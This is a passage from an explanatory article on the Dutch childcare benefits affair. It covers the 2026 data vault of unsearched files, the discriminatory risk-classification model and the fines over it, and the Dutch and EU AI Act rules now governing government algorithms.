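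The inquiry concluded that cabinet, parliament and judges had all been blind to people and to the law, and warned that it could happen again. It found the same pattern in social security, where the House had passed a law, in force from 2013, that fined people the full amount they had wrongly received, even though the Council of State had criticised the bill. The highest court for social security cases ruled in November 2014 that such fines had to match the degree of blame, almost five years before the Council of State's judges gave up the all-or-nothing approach. The comparison weakens the defence that strict legislation left judges no choice, although the two courts applied different laws.

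In May 2020 the Ministry of Finance reported its own tax authority to prosecutors on suspicion of discrimination and of knowingly demanding money that people did not owe. On 7 January 2021 the prosecution service decided not to open a criminal investigation, because it had too little evidence to suspect individual officials and the tax authority, as part of the state, is immune from prosecution. A few days later a group of parents filed a criminal complaint against Asscher, Wiebes, Snel, Hoekstra and Van Ark. Only the government or the House can order the prosecution of ministers for offences committed in office, even after they have left. Neither did, so none of the five has stood trial.

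### The data vault

On 15 April 2026 two state secretaries for finance, Eelco Eerenberg and Sandra Palmen, told the House about a closed digital archive that the tax authority had failed to search for years. Palmen was the official whose 2017 memorandum the Benefits office had set aside, and she was now responsible for redress. In their letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2026), they reported that this "data vault" held at least 64 million unsorted files. By July the count was about 25 million.

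The tax authority had set up the vault in 2019 because it was behind on deleting old files, which privacy law required it to do, but could not yet tell which ones it had to keep. It moved the files in bulk to the vault, where employees could not access them, and left small reference files in their place. The finance ministry mentioned the vault to the House twice that year. Nobody searched it for the interrogation committee in 2020, for the 2024 inquiry, or for requests about the tax authority's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The search for the 2024 inquiry also skipped the type of file used for the references, so it did not lead anyone to the vault.

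In July 2025, staff sorting old archives noticed folder names that suggested relevant documents. By the end of that year, two samples had confirmed that the vault held documents the 2024 inquiry should have received, along with some it had received. The state secretaries could say only that the tax authority still had to check whether the interrogation committee had also missed documents it should have received. That committee could demand only papers that had reached the most senior officials, so the staff folders may contain fewer documents it was entitled to see.

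BDO, an accountancy firm that had not worked for the tax authority before, reconstructed what had happened. *Datakluis* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), the state secretaries' letter of 10 July, quotes its findings at length. Knowledge of the vault was patchy, and each directorate searched its own systems without being instructed to include the vault. But people inside the tax authority had asked several times whether the search for the inquiry covered it. One employee asked twice in June 2022, when the tax authority was still collecting documents. BDO found no recorded answer and no change to the search. Interviewees also told BDO that someone had deleted files from the vault on request, and that the vault's database had logged the deletions.

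BDO looked at a second closed archive. Just after the criminal complaint of May 2020, the tax authority had secured the mailboxes and network drives of 1,020 employees involved with benefits. The state secretaries still had to find out whether these contained anything relevant.

The cabinet regretted telling the House late but denied any intent to withhold information, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026). Palmen had known of the vault since late July 2025, almost nine months before the letter. That delay is separate from the failure to search the vault between 2020 and 2024. For the earlier period, the unanswered questions show that the tax authority missed a chance to correct its search. This may have been deliberate, or the authority may have been struggling to meet the inquiry's deadlines, which BDO identified as its focus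 at the time.

The evidence of a conscious decision concerns the later silence about the vault. Joop's *En maar blijven liegen*, a polemical article on the opinion site of the broadcaster BNNVARA, relays an RTL Nieuws report based on internal documents. In late September 2025, officials discussed whether to inform the inspectorate that supervises government archives, and the advice was to leave the vault out of a letter to the inspectorate. The inspectorate heard of the vault only in April 2026 and considered reporting it desirable but not compulsory. Omtzigt called this a deliberate cover-up. The documents as described support his claim about the inspectorate, but they do not show that anyone hid the vault from the two parliamentary committees.

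Intent matters because deliberately withholding documents from a parliamentary inquiry is a crime. In September 2026 affected parents and business owners filed a complaint against officials of the ministry, the tax authority and the Benefits office, according to Nieuws.nl's *Aangifte over datakluis* (2026). Some members of the House also wanted prosecutors involved. Eerenberg refused to report his officials while it was unclear whether they had acted deliberately, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026). He pointed to further work by BDO and to an outside committee under Senna Maatoug, a former House member. The state secretaries had promised this committee access to any material it considered necessary, including confidential tax files, and the right to address the House directly.

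The state secretaries promised parents that the discovery would not affect any earlier decision to recognise someone as a victim. They also put off final decisions on citizens' requests for documents until they knew what the vault contained. In a case of 24 June 2026, however, the Council of State's judges saw no reason to wait for a search of the vault before ruling.

On 4 December 2026 the government released a first set of documents in response to a freedom of information request, as it told the House in *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The request was about whether officials should share documents from the data vault, not everything stored in it. More decisions on the request were to follow.

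## The risk model and the rules for government algorithms

The affair became known abroad as an algorithm scandal. The algorithm was the risk-classification model, which the Benefits office used from April 2013 to November 2019 to select applications for childcare and rent benefit for manual checks. The interrogation committee's remit did not cover risk profiles, so most of the evidence about the model comes from the Dutch data protection authority, the finance ministry and the 2024 inquiry.

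### From past corrections to a risk score

The model ran every month, before the office paid out. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators from experience and supplied examples of applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. The model then calculated which combination of indicators best distinguished correct applications from incorrect ones. For instance, two people registered at one address might be a single parent and a child, or two adults without children. The second household would rarely need childcare, so the model linked the number of residents to the number of children. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) explained this to the House that December, adding that the model calculated correlations and that nobody had established causes beforehand.

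Training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare. Each application got a risk score between 0 and 1, which was high only if several indicators were unfavourable at once. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 report by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives two accounts of which applications officials then checked. An employee said that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. The office said that in principle it checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. The finance ministry later counted about 26,000 childcare checks from 2014 to 2019, or more than 350 a month, which fits the second account better.

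An official, not the model, decided on a parent's benefit, but could not see which indicators had raised the score. The official usually asked the parent for documents, and a new applicant received no money until the check was over. Until October 2019, officials applied the all-or-nothing approach at this stage.

The office kept adding new examples, including the outcomes of earlier checks, so the model learned from whatever officials had counted as incorrect. A Benefits office study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined a sample of 600 childcare applications selected by the model. The office had sent 448 letters asking for information and received no reply, or an incomplete one, to 221. It sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases, although the law required one before it could stop a benefit. A parent who had misunderstood a letter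 could thus become an example of an incorrect application. Random checks would have shown how often other parents made the same mistakes, and the ministry later included random checks in its lessons for future models.

### Nationality, and two separate fines

The data protection authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July the tax authority told it that nationality played no part in selecting parents for extra checks. The director of the Benefits office corrected this statement in April 2019.

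One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office had used this indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said its use began in 2013, but nobody had documented the model's earlier training. The model treated parents with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

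The office needed to know whether foreign parents were entitled to benefit, but it could not determine this from nationality alone, because many foreigners living legally in the Netherlands are entitled to it. A more precise indicator would have combined nationality with residence status. The regulator therefore judged the use of nationality unnecessary and unlawful. It also found the practice discriminatory, because comparable applicants were treated differently without an objective justification. The office had dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

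The regulator found similar discrimination in the office's investigations of organised fraud, where staff searched databases by nationality without using the model. In 2014 they requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including people who were also Dutch. The search returned 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million: €1 million for the indicator in the model, €1 million for the fraud searches and €750,000 for storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The minister did not dispute the findings.

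The tax authority's fraud blacklist, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV), was a different system, a register of fraud signals covering both taxes and benefits. The tax authority switched it off in February 2020. The Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) puts the number of people on it at 270,000. DutchNews (2022) reported that only some of the parents in the benefits affair were among them. The fine for the blacklist was €3.7 million and covered six violations, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022). The largest part, €1 million, was for having no statutory basis. The rest was for an undefined purpose, incorrect data, excessive storage, poor security and a delay of more than a year in consulting the internal privacy supervisor.

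The risk model and the blacklist were connected in a few ways. In 2013 the office trained the first version of the model on corrected cases from the blacklist or its predecessor. About half of the people in the blacklist's benefits section were also on a monitoring list, which meant that all their applications were checked manually, and the outcomes of those checks were used as training examples too. But there was no automatic link between the systems, and people selected by the model were not routinely added to the blacklist.

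### Who the model selected

In April 2022 the finance ministry published its *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which compared the people whom officials had checked after selection by the model with everyone receiving the same benefit. For the second group, the analysts took one monthly run from the middle of each year from 2015 to 2019. The averages for childcare benefit were far apart:

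| | Selected for a check | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

These shares imply that a parent without Dutch nationality was roughly six times as likely to be selected as a Dutch parent, but they do not show how much of that difference came from the nationality indicator. The ministry could not isolate the effect of any single indicator, because the model weighed them together and the weights kept changing. It also pointed out that people on low incomes receive larger benefits and so could have more to repay. That partly explains why they were selected more often, but not why nationality should count separately.

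Removing the nationality field would not have removed all information about origin from the model, because it also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which everyone gets on registering in the Netherlands. Half of the selected childcare applicants had a number that was no more than two years old, while the median among all recipients was 28 years. According to the model's own data protection impact assessment, the indicator served to establish how long someone had been in the country.

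The ministry's figures cover only the model. After several dozen people complained of discrimination, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, examined data on all the office's working methods. It concluded in 2022 that these methods affected people of foreign origin "considerably more often". It found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, so in individual complaints the office has to prove that it did not discriminate.

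Statistics Netherlands (CBS) instead studied the people who were harmed. Its *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study of child protection measures in victims' families, compared the origin, households and economic position of recognised victims with those of a broad comparison group. Members of the House asked that year why Moroccan Dutch people were six times as likely to be victims as people of Dutch origin. The government replied that nobody had analysed the reasons and that CBS held no data on ethnicity.

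### Did an algorithm cause the scandal?

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) did much to spread the idea that the affair was an algorithm scandal. It argued that the model led to ethnic profiling and that the government had done too little to prevent this from happening again. But in its *FAQ Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty called the model a small but important part of the affair, alongside strict rules, harsh interpretations of the law and ruthless recovery of benefits.

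The order of events and the selection figures both support that modest description. The office adopted the all-or-nothing approach in 2009, four years before the model existed, and it found the CAF 11 parents through their childminding agency. By January 2024 the model had selected just over 80,000 people across both benefits, of whom about 5,500 were recognised victims of the affair. Even allowing for the different dates, the model had probably never selected most of the 44,000 victims recognised by October 2026.

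The Benefits office's 2024 study compared applications selected by the model with those selected by a much simpler procedure, "high benefit, high risk", which picked out childcare claims above a certain amount. Excluding files chosen because the parent was a known victim, 146 of 500 applicants selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 selected by amount. Being checked seems to have mattered more than being selected by a self-learning system.

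The study concluded that there was no sign that officials had treated the model's selections more harshly, but it could not compare how often each group lost money. The researchers had drawn fixed numbers of files for each outcome, such as a stopped or an increased benefit, which allowed them to compare only procedures. The comparison group for rent benefit was also unsuitable. Benefits office staff examined the files, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. Of the 600 childcare applicants the model selected, officials flagged 233 to have any later change handled manually, against 186 of 600 in the comparison group.

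The model arguably mattered because it steered officials towards poor, single and foreign parents, and the all-or-nothing approach could ruin only parents whose papers an official examined. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the cases the model selected. That share is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because officials were applying the strict rules and often acted because a reply was missing. They later applied the label of malice or gross negligence in 3,085 of 26,054 childcare selections, but nobody has counted the labels in a comparable group.

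The scores were also shared and used more widely than the ministry first reported. In December 2021 it told the House that CAF checks had not used the model. Four months later it disclosed in an analysis that a screening team involved in starting CAF investigations had received the scores. The office had also used them to help select addresses for joint inspections, and to decide whether to investigate people flagged by a partnership against terrorist financing. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that using scores for such partnerships had not directly led to benefits being stopped or corrected.

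The 2024 inquiry found that the model had poor technical provision, no statistically relevant indicators and no correction for bias, and concluded that it had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also criticised the office for confusing the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. The model was a discriminatory way of choosing some of the people to whom the office then applied rules that were already ruinous, but it was not the origin of the affair.

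### From promises to instruments

The office had stopped using the model for good in July 2020. Under the cabinet's letter of January 2021 and the motions that followed, ministries in the rest of government had to remove nationality from risk models where it did not belong, clean up contaminated data and screen their algorithms for discrimination. The data was hard to clean up. Customs, for example, had applications that still drew old second nationalities from a copy of a central tax database, and it did not hide them until 15 January 2021.

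Since December 2022 a public algorithm register has let government bodies describe which algorithms they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Government policy calls for registration of the most consequential ones, but no general statute requires it. In October 2024 the Court of Audit, which audits central government, reported that only 5% of the 433 AI systems it had counted were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

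The data protection authority has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms since January 2023. It identifies risks across sectors and brings other regulators together, but the role gave it no new power to ban or fine. It can still enforce privacy law, as it did against the Benefits office. The screening after 2021 missed a risk score that DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used until 2023 to select students for home visits. In 2024 the authority found the method discriminatory.

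Utrecht University developed a fundamental rights impact assessment (IAMA in Dutch) for the interior ministry in 2021. Officials completing it have to explain why they want an algorithm, which data it uses, how they will use its output and which rights it affects. The House asked the government in 2022 to make the assessment compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people, but it has no statutory force. In late 2024 the Benefits office was using it while testing a new model to select rent benefit claims, and had to complete the assessment before putting the model into regular use. In *Risicoprofilering* (2024), a note for members of the House, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens still warned of serious risks of discrimination in government risk selection.

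When the Court of Audit audits algorithms, it can examine the systems themselves, not just the paperwork. Its framework for these audits, published in January 2021, covers governance, data and models, privacy, security and ethics. In 2022 it tested nine government algorithms, and only three met all the basic requirements. Its findings put pressure on ministers but do not oblige them to stop using an algorithm. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate also reported that the probation services had used a faulty algorithm for years to estimate the risk of reoffending.

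### What the EU AI Act would require

The EU's AI Act, which applies directly in the Netherlands, classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The act exempts some systems that only prepare a human assessment, but never those that profile people. The Dutch regulator held in its 2021 decision that the Benefits office's model profiled people. A similar model would therefore very probably be high-risk, even if the office argued that it only decided the order of work.

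Because the office built the model itself, it would have the duties of both developer and user. It would have to check the training data for bias that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and logs, and let officials understand and override the output. The office would struggle to defend sending officials a case without the reasons for its score. Before first using the system, it would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. It would also have to tell applicants about the system and, on request, explain its role in any decision that significantly affected them.

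The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when the duties start. A ban on certain forms of social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025. It could cover an authority that reused a benefit score in an unrelated setting to people's disadvantage, but it does not forbid risk selection as such. The simpler procedure that selected claims above a fixed amount would fall outside the act, because a threshold set by officials is not AI.

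### Fair selection under a harsh law

All these instruments govern whom an authority checks and how it uses the software. A perfectly unbiased model would have selected a different mix of parents, but the same officials would have applied the same rules to them. It also would not have made the remedies work better. Parents and tenants lodged only 3,700 objections and 334 appeals for almost 93,000 selected applications. In the 2024 sample, 67 of the 600 childcare applicants selected by the model objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded, so many of the others might have succeeded too if they had tried.

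The objection is therefore right about the severity of the affair, which only the proportionate rule of 2019 and the law that followed it could reduce. But a proportionate rule does not make selection fair, because if the office checks a foreign parent more often than her neighbours, she still waits longer for her money and has more chances to miss a letter.

The AI Act connects the two problems in one place, the fundamental rights assessment. This must describe the harm a system is likely to do to the people it affects and what the authority will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. An honest assessment of the risk-classification model would have had to describe what the all-or-nothing approach could do to a selected parent, but it would not have required the office to abandon that approach.
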